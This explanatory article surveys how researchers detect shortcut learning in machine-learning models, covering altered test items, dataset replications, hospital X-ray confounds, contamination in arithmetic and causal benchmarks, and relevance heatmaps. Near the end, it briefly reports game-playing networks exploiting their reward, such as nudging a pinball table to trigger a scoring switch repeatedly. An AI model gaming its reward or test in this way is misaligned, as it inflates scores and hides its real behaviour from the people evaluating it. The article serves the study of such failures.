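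School problems rarely include facts that the solver doesn't need, so a reader might think the small kiwis should be left out. The main experiments didn't test people, so they don't show how many would make this mistake. The researchers gave two models eight solved examples in which the right solution ignored a similar remark. These examples should have helped if the models had merely misunderstood the convention, but Llama 3 8B did no better with them, and a Phi-3 model did slightly worse.

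The paper's broader hypothesis is that language models of the time could not reason logically and instead imitated steps from their training data. This already fitted poorly with GPT-4o, whose performance stayed steady when the numbers were changed. The hypothesis is even harder to apply to newer models, since GPT-5.4 Pro scored 82.5% on the corrected FrontierMath problems.

### Hidden constraints

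A right answer to an altered item can be as hard to interpret as a wrong one. In February 2026, a question spread on social media: should someone who wants to wash their car walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away? *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that all four chat assistants in the original post recommended walking, which would leave the car at home. In a later test of 53 models, only five answered correctly every time.

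A model may answer "drive" because it has inferred that the car has to be at the car wash, or because it treats driving as the safe choice whenever someone asks whether to walk or drive. To tell which, the researchers pair each question with one in which the constraint does not apply. For example, someone who only wants to buy a gift card at the car wash should walk.

They score a model by its selectivity:

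S = p_A − p_R

Here p_A is how often the model outputs the action the constraint requires when the constraint applies, and p_R is how often it outputs that action when the constraint does not apply. A model that always outputs "drive" has p_A and p_R both equal to 1, so its selectivity is 0.

The researchers wrote 100 pairs of everyday questions, with help from a language model, and changed as little as possible between the two versions. For example, changing "couch" to "lamp" replaces an object too heavy to carry with one a person can take on foot. Five people judged each version, and the researchers kept a pair only if at least four agreed on the best action in each version. They then asked ten models every question seven times, using the versions of the models available in July 2026.

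| | Chose the action when needed | Chose it when not needed | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% | 0.88 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 17% | 0.83 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% | 0.41 |
| Human raters | 96% | 10% | 0.87 |

All ten models applied an absent constraint more often than they missed a real one. Claude Opus 4.6 came first on the questions where the constraint applied but fourth by selectivity. The best model did about as well as the human raters, whose score is somewhat inflated because the researchers had also used the raters' judgements to select the questions.

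The models also still make the original car-wash mistake. When something had to be at the destination, they chose the right action 73% of the time on average, compared with 92–100% for other kinds of constraint. When asked whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tyres fitted, they correctly said "drive" only 46% of the time on average.

Li and colleagues varied the distance to the car wash from 10 metres to 100 kilometres and measured how strongly each of seven models with public parameters favoured walking. If a model's answer depended only on the need to bring the car, distance would make no difference. In all seven, the preference for walking weakened with distance, much as it did for a trip to a coffee shop. The need for the car shifted the preference towards driving at every distance but did not remove the effect of distance.

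At 100 metres, six of the seven models answered "walk". GPT-OSS-120B answered "drive", but it favoured walking only weakly even for a coffee shop 10 metres away. Its right answer therefore came largely from a general leaning towards driving, and a test with only the original question would have credited it with noticing the constraint.

Unpaired scores can also make a remedy look better than it is. Telling GPT-5.4 to list the necessary conditions before answering raised its score on a separate set of 500 questions from 65.8% to 74.8%. On the controlled pairs, the same instruction slightly lowered its selectivity, because the model more often applied constraints that were absent.

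Automatic graders need similar care. A GPT-5.4 grader that was given the constraint each pair was about marked 95 of 96 right answers wrong on questions with that constraint removed. When it was given only the question, the right answer and the model's response, it made no mistakes on 480 responses.

### Defining a concept and using it

Researchers can keep the concept the same and change the task. Mancoridis and colleagues found that the models they tested defined concepts correctly and then often misapplied them. In their formal account, a keystone is a set of questions that no person could answer all correctly while misunderstanding the concept. A keystone is a valid test of a language model only if the model's possible misunderstandings are the same as people's. If a model passes the keystone but still has the concept wrong, they call this potemkin understanding, after the sham villages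 of the Russian story.

The held-out guarantee still applies to further exam questions from the same source. It is doubtful whether a model that does well on those questions would also do well on a different task, though an examiner would assume so for a person.

The experiment tested seven models from 2024 and early 2025 on 32 concepts, such as analogy, Pareto optimality and the sunk cost fallacy. After defining a concept correctly, Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed 23% of the time when asked to produce an example that met certain conditions, and Qwen2-VL failed 62% of the time. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before answering, failed 39% of the time on this task and 52% of the time when asked to edit an example.

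Nobody tested whether people who can define these concepts can also do the other tasks. The researchers treat that ability as following from the definition of a keystone. But many students can recite a definition but not apply it, and writing a Shakespearean sonnet is harder than describing one. Some of the failures may therefore reflect a lack of skill rather than a strange idea of the concept.

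That objection is weaker when a model only has to judge whether a ready-made example fits, which requires no writing. The models still misjudged more than a quarter of these examples. The objection is weakest when a model rejects its own work, as GPT-4o did when it said that two words it had just offered as a rhyme did not rhyme. The difficulty of writing a rhyme explains why a model fails to write one, but not why it offers words that it can recognise as not rhyming.

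### How long the findings last

Most of these experiments used models that newer ones have replaced. BERT dates from 2018, and the results for HANS and the contrast sets come from models trained on one dataset at a time. The sentence-pair experiments of November 2026 suggest that current models do better, since they got 93–98% of new items right when the items lacked the best-known cues. The car-wash experiments are the most recent evidence here of a persistent weakness.

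Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, measured how quickly such results go out of date. They repeated the experiments behind 50 widely cited findings, using 20 language models from eight developers, released between July 2024 and September 2026. For each finding, they fitted a trend to the effect's size and estimated how much of the effect remained at the end of September 2026. They called a finding expired if a fifth or less of the original effect remained.

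| Verdict | Findings | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Expired | 22 (44%) | Miscounting letters, failing at arithmetic in other number bases |
| Weakened | 17 (34%) | The reversal curse, trouble with questions that combine two facts |
| Persists | 8 (16%) | Mostly matters of preference and judgement |
| Strengthened | 3 (6%) | Models favouring their own answers when grading |

Most of the findings had vanished or substantially weakened within 15 months of publication. Five of the nine findings about reasoning had expired. An expired finding can still hold for some models, because findings were judged by the overall trend.

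Arithmetic in other number bases is a test with altered items. In base ten, 27 + 15 is 42, but in base eight it is 44, so a model that has only memorised base-ten sums gives the wrong answer. Models used to do much worse in unfamiliar bases, but that gap has largely closed. The reversal curse is a failure of consistency. A model that has learned a fact in one direction, such as who someone's mother is, may be unable to say who that mother's child is. Models still have this weakness, though less than they used to.

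Queen and Zou reran the original studies' tests, which had been public for some time. The experiment with HANS shows that a model can learn to pass such a test by training on similar items. Some findings may have expired for that reason rather than because models gained the general ability. Such training is unlikely to explain all of them, since they cover behaviors as different as counting letters, inventing references, and giving up a right answer when a user objects.

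Published studies also tend to be out of date when they appear. *When Technology Outruns Science* (2026) examined 1,845 published comparisons of language models and found that the median model was 474 days old, or nearly 16 months, when the comparison appeared online. In 2026, 69% of the comparisons involved models at least a year old. Turner (2026), in *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, gives the example of a paper from April 2026 that drew conclusions about generative AI in general from the answers of GPT-4o, a model from 2024. To find out whether a current model still takes a particular shortcut, a reader usually has to repeat the test, preferably with changes that no developer has had the chance to train on.

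## Fresh test sets and data from other places

Researchers can also collect new test items instead of altering the old ones. Items collected the same way as the originals have the same cues, so a shortcut still works on them, and a lower score suggests overfitting or contamination. In items from another source, such as a different hospital, those cues may be missing or may go with different answers, so a lower score can show that the model relied on a shortcut.

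### ImageNet and CIFAR-10 collected again

The essay from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems cites a count of more than 15,000 papers with results on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Researchers kept the changes that raised their scores, so over the years they may have fitted their models to those particular test pictures.

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, 2019) checked this by repeating the process used to make the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test sets. For ImageNet, they searched the same photo-sharing site for pictures uploaded at about the same time as the originals, and paid online workers to pick out the ones that showed each category. The new test sets had 10,000 pictures for ImageNet and 2,000 for CIFAR-10.

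| Model | Benchmark | Original test | New test | Original rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet | ImageNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| ResNet-152 | ImageNet | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
| VGG-19 | ImageNet | 74.2% | 61.9% | 43 | 44 |
| AlexNet | ImageNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |
| PyramidNet | CIFAR-10 | 98.4% | 95.5% | 1 | 1 |
| Wide ResNet | CIFAR-10 | 95.9% | 89.7% | 16 | 14 |
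| cuda-convnet | CIFAR-10 | 88.5% | 77.5% | 30 | 30 |

Every model did worse on the new pictures, but the order hardly changed. To find the cause, Recht and colleagues split the drop into three parts. In terms of accuracy:

old score − new score = (old score − A) + (A − A′) + (A′ − new score)

Here A is the accuracy the model would have on unlimited pictures from the old source, and A′ is the same for the new source. The first bracket measures how far developers had fitted the model to the old test, the second measures the difference between the sources, and the third comes from chance. With 10,000 pictures, chance accounts for only about one percentage point.

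Later models lost less accuracy than earlier ones on the new tests. They should have lost the most if fitting to the old test were the main cause, because they had more rounds of tuning behind them. On ImageNet, the new score was roughly 1.11 times the old one minus 20.2 points, so each extra point on the old test went with slightly more than one on the new test. On CIFAR-10, each extra point went with about 1.7. The researchers could not rule out that tuning accounted for an equal drop in every model's score, but the results fit a difference between the sources much better.

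The researchers found a likely difference in how the workers had chosen the pictures. At least ten workers judged each candidate picture, and its selection frequency is the share of them who said it showed the category. From the same pool, they made three versions of the new ImageNet test and removed any wrongly labelled pictures by hand.

| How they chose the pictures | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy |
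|---|---|---|
| To match the original test | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| At least 0.7 for every picture | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| The highest in each category | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

A detail of data cleaning moved the average score by 14 points. In a small experiment on CIFAR-10, people did about as well on the new pictures that were hardest for the models as on the original ones, so those new pictures were apparently harder only for the models.

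*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (2020) argues that the matching was biased because a few workers can only estimate a picture's selection frequency. Suppose a pool has three times as many pictures that 60% of all workers would select as pictures that 80% would. Among the pictures that exactly eight of ten workers select, more than half will be 60% pictures, and the average true frequency will be about 69% instead of 80%. ImageNet's builders had already kept only pictures with high selection frequencies, so a picture in the new test could be less clear than one in the old test with the same measured frequency. Some of the 11.8-point drop therefore came from the replication and not from the models.

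### Competitions with a hidden half

Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions, provides a cleaner check on tuning to the test set. It usually splits each test set at random into a public part, on which competitors see their scores during the competition, and a private part, which decides the winner. Both parts come from the same source, so any large gap between the scores must come from fitting to the public part.

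In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019) compared public and private test scores in 120 competitions, each with at least 1,000 entries. The largest competition they examined closely had 35,247 entries and about 249,000 items in each of the public and private parts of the test set. The two scores nearly always agreed closely. In competitions scored by accuracy, the gap was typically under one percentage point, even among the top tenth of entries.

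The exceptions had other problems. One competition had not split its data randomly, and another had a public test of only 90 items. A third had about 4,000 brain recordings, but they came from seven people, so the test had far fewer independent examples than that. Roelofs and colleagues suggest using at least 10,000 test examples to protect against this kind of overfitting.

These results are evidence that the held-out guarantee holds even when test sets are used more heavily than the theory allows. They don't show whether a model relies on shortcuts, because a random split puts the same cues in the training and test sets.

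### New arithmetic problems

Language models need a further check, because their developers may have trained them on the test itself. GSM8K, a widely used set of school arithmetic problems, has been public since 2021. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024), Zhang, Da and colleagues had people write GSM1k, a set of 1,205 similar problems, without help from a language model.

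The people who wrote the new problems saw three GSM8K problems as examples and aimed for a set number of steps. Another person solved each new problem without seeing the answer, and the researchers discarded the problem if the two answers differed. They also matched the size of the answers to those in GSM8K. People shown four GSM8K problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, against 20% for guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.4 new problems or 4.1 old ones, so the new problems were no harder.

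The worst-affected models scored 8% lower on the new problems in GSM1k than on GSM8K. Nearly every version of the Phi and Mistral models did worse on the new problems. This is better evidence than a gap in one model, because a score of 70% on 1,205 problems has a margin of error of about 2.6 points. The relationship was loose, but models that gave a higher probability to the text of GSM8K's test problems tended to have larger gaps, so some of those problems had probably been in their training data.

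The leading models of the time, including those from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, showed little or no gap. Either their developers had kept the test out of the training data, or the models could do the arithmetic whether or not they had seen the test. Zhang and colleagues favour the second explanation, because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a gap, and it seems unlikely that the company had protected only its largest model. Overfitted models could also solve many of the new problems. Phi-2, for example, scored 6% lower on them but still solved over half.

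The models in that study date from 2024 or earlier. Contamination remains a problem, since coding models have reproduced fixes from SWE-bench Verified. But current models also did well on the sentence pairs that Talman and Chatzikyriakidis collected in November 2026.

A new test that closely imitates an old one can contain the same cues, as the new pairs in MNLI's style did, and GSM1k may too. If its problems, like those in GSM8K, leave out facts that the solver doesn't need, a model that uses every number it is given would do no worse on the new problems.

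### Stable rankings

Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) reports that the computer scientist Moritz Hardt calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning". Statisticians advised locking test sets away, but researchers put them on the internet and reused them for years, and the field still made progress. Hardt's explanation, in the essay from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, is that a model's accuracy seldom carries over from one dataset to another, but the order of the models largely does. On this view, benchmarks are scientifically useful mainly for ranking models.

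Recht and colleagues tested one set of trained models on pictures very similar to those in the original test set. For a much harder comparison, Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) built *ImageNot*, a dataset as large as ImageNet's usual training set, with 1,000 categories of 1,000 pictures each, but as different from ImageNet as they could make it. None of the categories came from ImageNet. A program chose the pictures from a web collection by comparing their captions with dictionary definitions, and nobody checked the labels. A classifier trained to tell the two datasets apart was right 97% of the time.

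The researchers then trained nine well-known types of image classifier on ImageNot from scratch. They allowed each the same amount of tuning, so that they could not keep adjusting one until it reached the expected rank. The nine ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. Nine models can be ranked in 362,880 orders, so the match is very unlikely to be due to chance.

Accuracies were much lower on ImageNot (about 40% to 60%) than on ImageNet (about 57% to 85%), but on both, the best model was about one and a half times as accurate as AlexNet, the oldest. If researchers had used ImageNot in the 2010s, they would probably have judged the same inventions to be improvements.

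Salaudeen and Hardt also cite a 40–45% drop in accuracy when models trained on ImageNet were tested on ObjectNet, which shows everyday objects in unusual positions. In *What Makes ImageNet Look Unlike LAION*, Shirali and Hardt used web captions to rebuild ImageNet's categories and found that ImageNet-trained models were much less accurate on the rebuilt version. They attribute this to ImageNet's builders choosing pictures by looking at them, which favoured simple, stereotyped views of each object.

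Rankings are not always stable either. *LOVM* (2023) reports that ranking vision-language models by their ImageNet accuracy misses real changes in order between datasets. Rankings are more likely to hold when the models' scores are far apart. The nine classifiers spanned a decade of progress. D'Amour and colleagues, however, trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 whose scores were nearly equal, and those scores hardly predicted how the copies would rank on altered pictures.

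Hardt thinks the argument is weaker for language models. Their developers train them on different and often unknown collections of web text, so one model may outrank a better one because it was trained on more material relevant to the test. Hardt proposes fine-tuning every model on the same test-relevant material before comparing them.

Combining many tasks into one ranking causes another problem, because adding a model can reverse the order of two others whose results haven't changed. Suppose model X beats model Y on three of five tasks and loses on the other two, so X has the better average rank, 1.4 to 1.6. If a weak third model comes last on the three tasks X won but beats X, though not Y, on the other two, X's average rank becomes 1.8 and Y's stays at 1.6, so Y now leads.

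### Rankings and shared shortcuts

A stable ranking of models does not show that the better ones understand more, because they may only be better at using the same shortcut. Suppose three models answer yes-or-no questions only by following a cue, and differ in how reliably they detect it. If a model detects the cue correctly with probability r, and the cue points to the correct answer on a share c of the items, the model's accuracy is rc + (1 − r)(1 − c).

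| How often the model reads the cue correctly | Cue right on 95% of items | Cue right on 70% | Cue right on 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 77% | 62% | 44% |
| 90% | 86% | 66% | 42% |
| 99% | 94% | 70% | 40% |

None of these models does the task, but their ranking stays the same on a second dataset if the cue is usually right there, and reverses only if the cue is usually wrong.

In the example, weakening the cue narrows the gap between the models' scores from 17 points to 8. In the ImageNet replication, the gaps between models grew slightly on the new test. The progress on ImageNet therefore probably did not come mainly from cues that were weaker in the new pictures. It could still have come from cues that were equally strong in both sets, which is quite possible because the pictures came from the same website by the same procedure.

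ImageNot excludes cues found only in ImageNet, but each classifier was also trained on ImageNot and could learn that dataset's own cues. A classifier that is better at finding any predictive pattern, whether an object or a background, would score higher on both datasets. In the UrbanCars experiment, the classifier that ranked first by ordinary accuracy ranked last when both cues were misleading. Salaudeen and Hardt warn against extending their result from comparing designs to measuring capabilities.

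### Pneumonia in three hospital systems

In data from another source, the cue may no longer go with the answer. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network in Indiana. Pneumonia was present in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images, compared with 1.2% of those from the NIH and 1.0% of those from Indiana.

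They trained classifiers on images from the NIH, Mount Sinai or both, and tested them on new patients. They measured AUC, the chance that a model scores a random image with pneumonia higher than a random image without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

| Trained on | Tested at NIH | Tested at Mount Sinai | Tested on both, pooled | Tested in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
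| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |
| No images, only the name of the hospital | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.861 | 0.5 |

The model trained on both hospitals seemed excellent on the pooled test, with an AUC of 0.931, but its AUC fell to 0.815 in Indiana. The hospital mix in the bottom row may explain the drop. About 91% of the pneumonia cases in the pooled data came from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of the other images came from the NIH. If we pair a random pneumonia case with a random image from the other group, the pneumonia case is from Mount Sinai and the other image is from the NIH about 73% of the time. A rule based only on the hospital ranks all of those pairs correctly. In another 25% of pairs, both images come from the same hospital, and the rule gets half of those right by chance. Its AUC is therefore about 0.86, without any information about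 the patient's lungs.

The model did at least as well in Indiana as within each of its own hospitals, where it scored 0.733 and 0.805. The pooled score was misleading because the model could raise it by telling the hospitals apart. The difference would matter to a doctor. When the researchers set the model to catch at least 95% of pneumonia cases, it wrongly flagged 29% of the images without pneumonia in the pooled test, but 77% of those from Indiana and 77% of those from the NIH alone.

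A separate classifier identified the hospital from the image in more than 99.9% of NIH and Mount Sinai cases. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner to mark the patient's left or right side, but most parts of the image were enough on their own. Within Mount Sinai, a classifier could tell ward patients from emergency patients every time. The two departments used scanners from different makers, and the hospital's archive showed the emergency images with light and dark reversed. Zech and colleagues noticed this only after looking through the images by hand.

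To test whether the model was using the difference in pneumonia rates, the researchers chose new groups of 10,000 patients from each hospital. In every version, 5% of patients overall had pneumonia, but the split of cases between the hospitals varied.

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at NIH | AUC on the pooled test | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
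| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

As a patient's hospital became a stronger predictor of the diagnosis, the model scored higher on the pooled test but generally lower in Indiana. A developer who chose the model with the highest pooled test score would have picked the one that scored lowest in Indiana.

The figures for Indiana are imprecise because only 39 of the images from there showed pneumonia. The 0.815, for example, has a 95% confidence interval of 0.745 to 0.885. The hospitals also differed in how they decided that an image showed pneumonia. At Mount Sinai, the labelling program counted cases in which a radiologist had mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility. Models trained at one hospital did significantly worse at the other, but not significantly worse in Indiana.

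### COVID-19 from chest X-rays

In 2020, many research groups reported detecting COVID-19 accurately from chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt the kind of dataset these groups had used. It had 408 COVID-19 images, mostly from figures in scientific papers, and 112,120 NIH images of other patients. Any consistent difference between the two sources, however trivial, therefore separated the diagnoses perfectly.

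Models trained on this data did very well on held-out images from the same sources, but lost half of their predictive performance on images from hospitals around Valencia in Spain. Performance also fell sharply when models were trained on the Spanish data, where both kinds of image came from one region, and tested on the first dataset. One of the Spanish collections came from a single hospital and the other from several, and they covered different periods, so taking both from one region had not removed the cues.

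DeGrave and colleagues considered other explanations. Simpler models had the same problem, so the cause was not that the model was too complex. The Spanish labels came from laboratory tests, so some infected patients might have had no visible signs of the disease. But the gap remained when the researchers counted only patients in whom a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19.

They also changed possible cues directly, as Pfungst had done with the horse. Many X-rays have a letter or token marking the patient's left or right side, and the style of these markers differed between the sources. Swapping the markers between an image with COVID-19 and one without multiplied the model's odds of COVID-19 by about a million for the image without it, and divided them by nearly 300 for the image with it. When random patches of the same size were swapped 1,000 times instead, only about four swaps raised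 the odds by more, and none lowered them by more. In another image, moving the shoulders to the top edge, where they tended to be in the COVID-19 images, multiplied the odds by about 700. These are single examples, but the effects are very large for changes that have nothing to do with the lungs.

Some of these cues worked in the other dataset too. In both datasets, patients were positioned differently in COVID-19 images than in other images, and models could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in images from new hospitals. If more men than women had COVID-19 in both places, a model could improve its score in both by recognising men. DeGrave and colleagues therefore think that less than half of the original performance came from real signs of disease. They did not measure that share directly, but their evidence shows that a good score at a new hospital does not rule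 out shortcuts.

### Other external validations

Many developers did not test at a new hospital. *A Literature Review on the Use of Artificial Intelligence*, published in 2022, covers 23 studies of COVID-19 imaging. Seven tested their models on independent data, including only one of the 11 that used chest X-rays.

A model can fail when just one class of test images comes from a new source. *Evaluation of deep learning for COVID‐19 diagnosis* (2021) describes a model trained to separate COVID-19 images from normal ones, then tested with normal images from a different collection. It still recognised 96% of the COVID-19 cases but classified essentially none of the normal images correctly. Its overall accuracy was 48%, about what guessing would give.

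Lower scores elsewhere can also have ordinary causes, such as a difference in how the images were labeled. *Accurate and intelligent diagnosis of pediatric pneumonia* (2023) compares results on a public collection of children's X-rays from Guangzhou with results from a hospital in Hainan. The average score, on a scale from 0 to 1, was up to 0.19 lower on the Hainan images, and the drop was greatest for viral pneumonia. But the Hainan diagnoses also took account of tests for the pathogen, so the task may have been harder there.

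Some models do well on independent data. In *Ensemble localized patch residual convolution neural networks for pneumonia detection*, from April 2026, a model developed on the Guangzhou images reached 93% accuracy on a separate collection. The model is therefore unlikely to have depended on something peculiar to the Guangzhou images, though a cue common to both collections could still have helped.

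### Shortcuts that work on other datasets

In *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?*, Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio (2025) looked for such cues in ImageNet. A computer can break any picture down into wave patterns, or frequencies, from broad changes in brightness to fine detail. The researchers call a small set of frequencies a shortcut if a model can recognise a category from those frequencies alone. Most of the shortcuts they found corresponded to textures.

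The newer search took about nine days of computing for ImageNet, while an earlier method would have needed an estimated 354. The newer search starts with large blocks of frequencies, tries many random selections of 60% of them, and keeps the selections from which the model best recognises the category. It then repeats this with smaller blocks inside the selections it kept. After six rounds, about 5% of the frequencies are left (0.6⁶ is 0.047).

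The most extreme category was "window screen". ResNet-18 recognised 66% of the ordinary pictures of window screens, but 94% when the researchers kept only the selected frequencies.

Categories with these shortcuts generally had higher accuracy than other categories on ImageNet, on the replication by Recht and colleagues, and on pictures with added noise, blur or weather effects, all of which preserve texture. The advantage largely disappeared on sketches, and the shortcut categories did worse than the others on cartoons, paintings and toys. A researcher who tested only on new photographs would therefore have concluded that the models were robust to change.

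Recognising a window screen by its mesh is reasonable for sorting photographs but not for recognising one in a drawing. Wang and colleagues point out that a model that can use a texture alone may also use other features when it has the whole picture. Of their four models, the one that relied most on frequency shortcuts did better than ResNet-50 on both the replication and the damaged pictures, so the shortcuts had evidently not stopped it from learning other features.

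### Questions written by a program

A program that writes new questions on demand can reduce contamination, since no model can have memorised a question that did not exist when it was trained. *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, from October 2026, examines one such program, CLADDER, which has written yes-or-no questions about cause and effect since 2023. Models can still learn the patterns in CLADDER's questions.

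Many CLADDER questions describe how several things affect one another, give the chance of an outcome with and without some treatment, and ask whether the treatment makes the outcome more likely. Some give as many as seven probabilities. For two of the ten question types, comparing the first two probabilities and checking whether the question says "increase" or "decrease" is nearly always enough to answer correctly.

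The researchers generated 9,866 new questions and trained a random forest, a simple model that takes a vote among many decision trees, on superficial features of the text. It got 87% right, about the same as current language models. They also fine-tuned four language models that had probably never seen CLADDER. Training on 16,000 examples raised all four models' scores from between 52% and 64% to above 94%.

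Next, the researchers deleted the background conditions and the description of what affects what, which formal causal reasoning requires. Five leading models lost only 0.6 to 4.2 points. Even without the probabilities needed to calculate an answer, they stayed 11 to 21 points above chance. The questions therefore contain cues that the models can use.

The researchers also tested the models on CounterBench, a separate benchmark of similar questions. The leading models scored between 48.6% and 52.2%, about what guessing would give, while the random forest trained on CLADDER scored 79.1%. The researchers concluded that the language models had most likely picked up patterns specific to CLADDER from its widely copied datasets.

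The random forest's score means that CounterBench also has superficial cues, some of them shared with CLADDER. The leading models' scores are surprisingly low. Unclear wording or a faulty answer key could also produce such scores, and someone would have to read the questions to find out.

The paper recommends comparing language models with a simple model trained on the same public questions. On CLADDER the simple model scores 87%, so a language model that scores 90% is only three points above what a model can achieve using superficial features.

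## Looking inside the model: heatmaps and mechanisms

New or altered test items expose a shortcut only if they change the cue it relies on. Researchers can also examine how a model reached an answer, which may point them to a cue nobody thought to test. For image models, they usually make a heatmap, which shows an explanation method's estimate of how much each part of the input contributed to the answer. For language models, they increasingly trace the model's internal computation.

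### The horse pictures

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared two image classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs showing 20 kinds of object. One was a deep neural network pretrained on ImageNet. The other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that computes statistics from small patches of a picture and adds up the evidence from them.

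The network and the Fisher vector classifier did almost equally well on horses, with average precision scores of 81.6 and 80.5 out of 100. Average precision measures how consistently a model ranks pictures with a horse above pictures without one. Their heatmaps looked quite different, though. The network's heatmaps highlighted the horse and rider. The Fisher vector classifier's heatmaps highlighted the lower left corner of some pictures, where there was a small tag with the picture's source.

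About a fifth of the horse pictures in both the training and test sets had such a tag. Samek and Müller (2019), in *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, explain that a program had collected the benchmark's pictures from the photo-sharing site Flickr, where horse pictures often carried a copyright mark. The organisers and competitors had overlooked the tags for years.

The researchers then edited the pictures. When they cut the tag out of a horse picture, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse, while the network's output hardly changed. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow, the Fisher vector classifier labelled it "horse". These edits confirmed that the classifier relied on the tag, as the heatmap had suggested.

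A tag on a fifth of the pictures cannot by itself produce a score of 80. The classifier also relied on the hurdles in pictures of show jumping. It recognised boats mainly by the water in the lower part of the picture, and it treated the boats as evidence against "boat" where the boats hid the water. It labelled a shipwreck on dry land as an aeroplane.

Lapuschkin and colleagues also checked whether scores alone would have revealed this behavior. Comparing the two models class by class drew attention to birds, dogs and sheep, on which the Fisher vector classifier did much worse, but not to horses or boats. Comparing groups of horse pictures was also misleading, because both models found more of the horses in pictures with hurdles, which suggested that both used the hurdles. The heatmaps showed that the network instead relied on the horses themselves, which faced the camera in mid-jump.

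### How relevance propagation works

The researchers made their heatmaps with layer-wise relevance propagation. It starts from the model's score for a class, such as "horse", and passes that score back through the network one layer at a time. Each neuron (a small unit of the network's computation) divides its share among the neurons that fed it, in proportion to what they contributed:

R_i = Σ_j (z_ij / Σ_i z_ij) × R_j

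Here R_j is the relevance of neuron j, and z_ij is the amount neuron i contributed to it. If a neuron has a relevance of 8 and its two inputs contributed 3 and 1, they receive 6 and 2. The total stays the same at every layer, so the relevances of all the pixels p add up to the model's output for the picture x:

Σ_p R_p = f(x)

If the horse score is 8 and the tag's pixels have a total relevance of 5, the method attributes five-eighths of the score to the tag. Pixels that count against the class have negative relevance.

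The sum rule helps keep track of the total, but it doesn't guarantee that the total is divided correctly. A method that assigned all 8 points to a randomly chosen corner would also satisfy it. Several versions of relevance propagation exist, each defining a neuron's contribution differently, and Lapuschkin and colleagues needed different versions for their two classifiers. This is why the edited pictures are such important evidence for their case.

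Many other heatmaps are based on gradients, which measure how much the score would change if a pixel changed slightly. The researchers applied both methods to a network that plays Breakout, a video game in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. Relevance propagation highlighted the ball, while the gradient map highlighted the area around it, because moving the ball there would have changed the expected score most.

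The Breakout heatmaps also changed as the network learned. Relevance moved first to the ball, then to the paddle, and later to the sides of the brick wall, where the network had begun to dig tunnels, as skilled human players do. But if the network lost a ball while the paddle was far from the centre, it stopped playing until a random move restarted the game. In a pinball game, the heatmaps showed no relevance on the flippers, because the network had learned to nudge the table so that the ball passed over a scoring switch repeatedly. Both networks scored above human level, and no one could have detected either habit from the scores alone.

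### Grouping the heatmaps

Checking thousands of heatmaps takes as long as checking thousands of pictures, so Lapuschkin and colleagues developed Spectral Relevance Analysis, which sorts heatmaps into groups so that a person can look at a few examples from each.

A program computes a heatmap for every picture in a class and shrinks them all to the same size, 20 by 20 squares in the main experiments. It then links each heatmap to the few others most like it. It records the links in a table W, where an entry is 1 for a linked pair and 0 otherwise, and puts the number of links each heatmap has on the diagonal of a second table, D. The groups can be read from the eigenvalues, a set of characteristic numbers, of the matrix

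L = D − W

The number of zero eigenvalues equals the number of completely separate groups. Four heatmaps linked in two separate pairs give the eigenvalues 0, 0, 2 and 2. Adding one link between the pairs changes the eigenvalues to 0, 0.59, 2 and 3.41. The second value is still small, and the jump after it suggests two loosely connected groups. Real heatmaps rarely separate completely, so the researchers looked for such jumps in the eigenvalues of a rescaled version of L.

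The program found four groups among the Fisher vector classifier's horse pictures. The relevance was on the horse and rider in one group, on hurdles and similar surroundings in another, and on the tag in the other two, one of upright pictures and one of wide pictures. Grouping the photographs themselves didn't separate the tagged ones, because the tag covers so few pixels. A person still had to look at each group and decide whether its feature was a legitimate sign of a horse.

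The method then found a cue in the better model, the deep network. The network accepted only square pictures, so the researchers had scaled each photograph and filled the empty strips by repeating the pixels at its edge. In aeroplane pictures the strips were mostly plain blue, because the edge was sky. Among the aeroplane heatmaps, the method found a small group with strong relevance along the top and bottom borders. The researchers had missed this cue when they inspected heatmaps for all 20 classes by eye.

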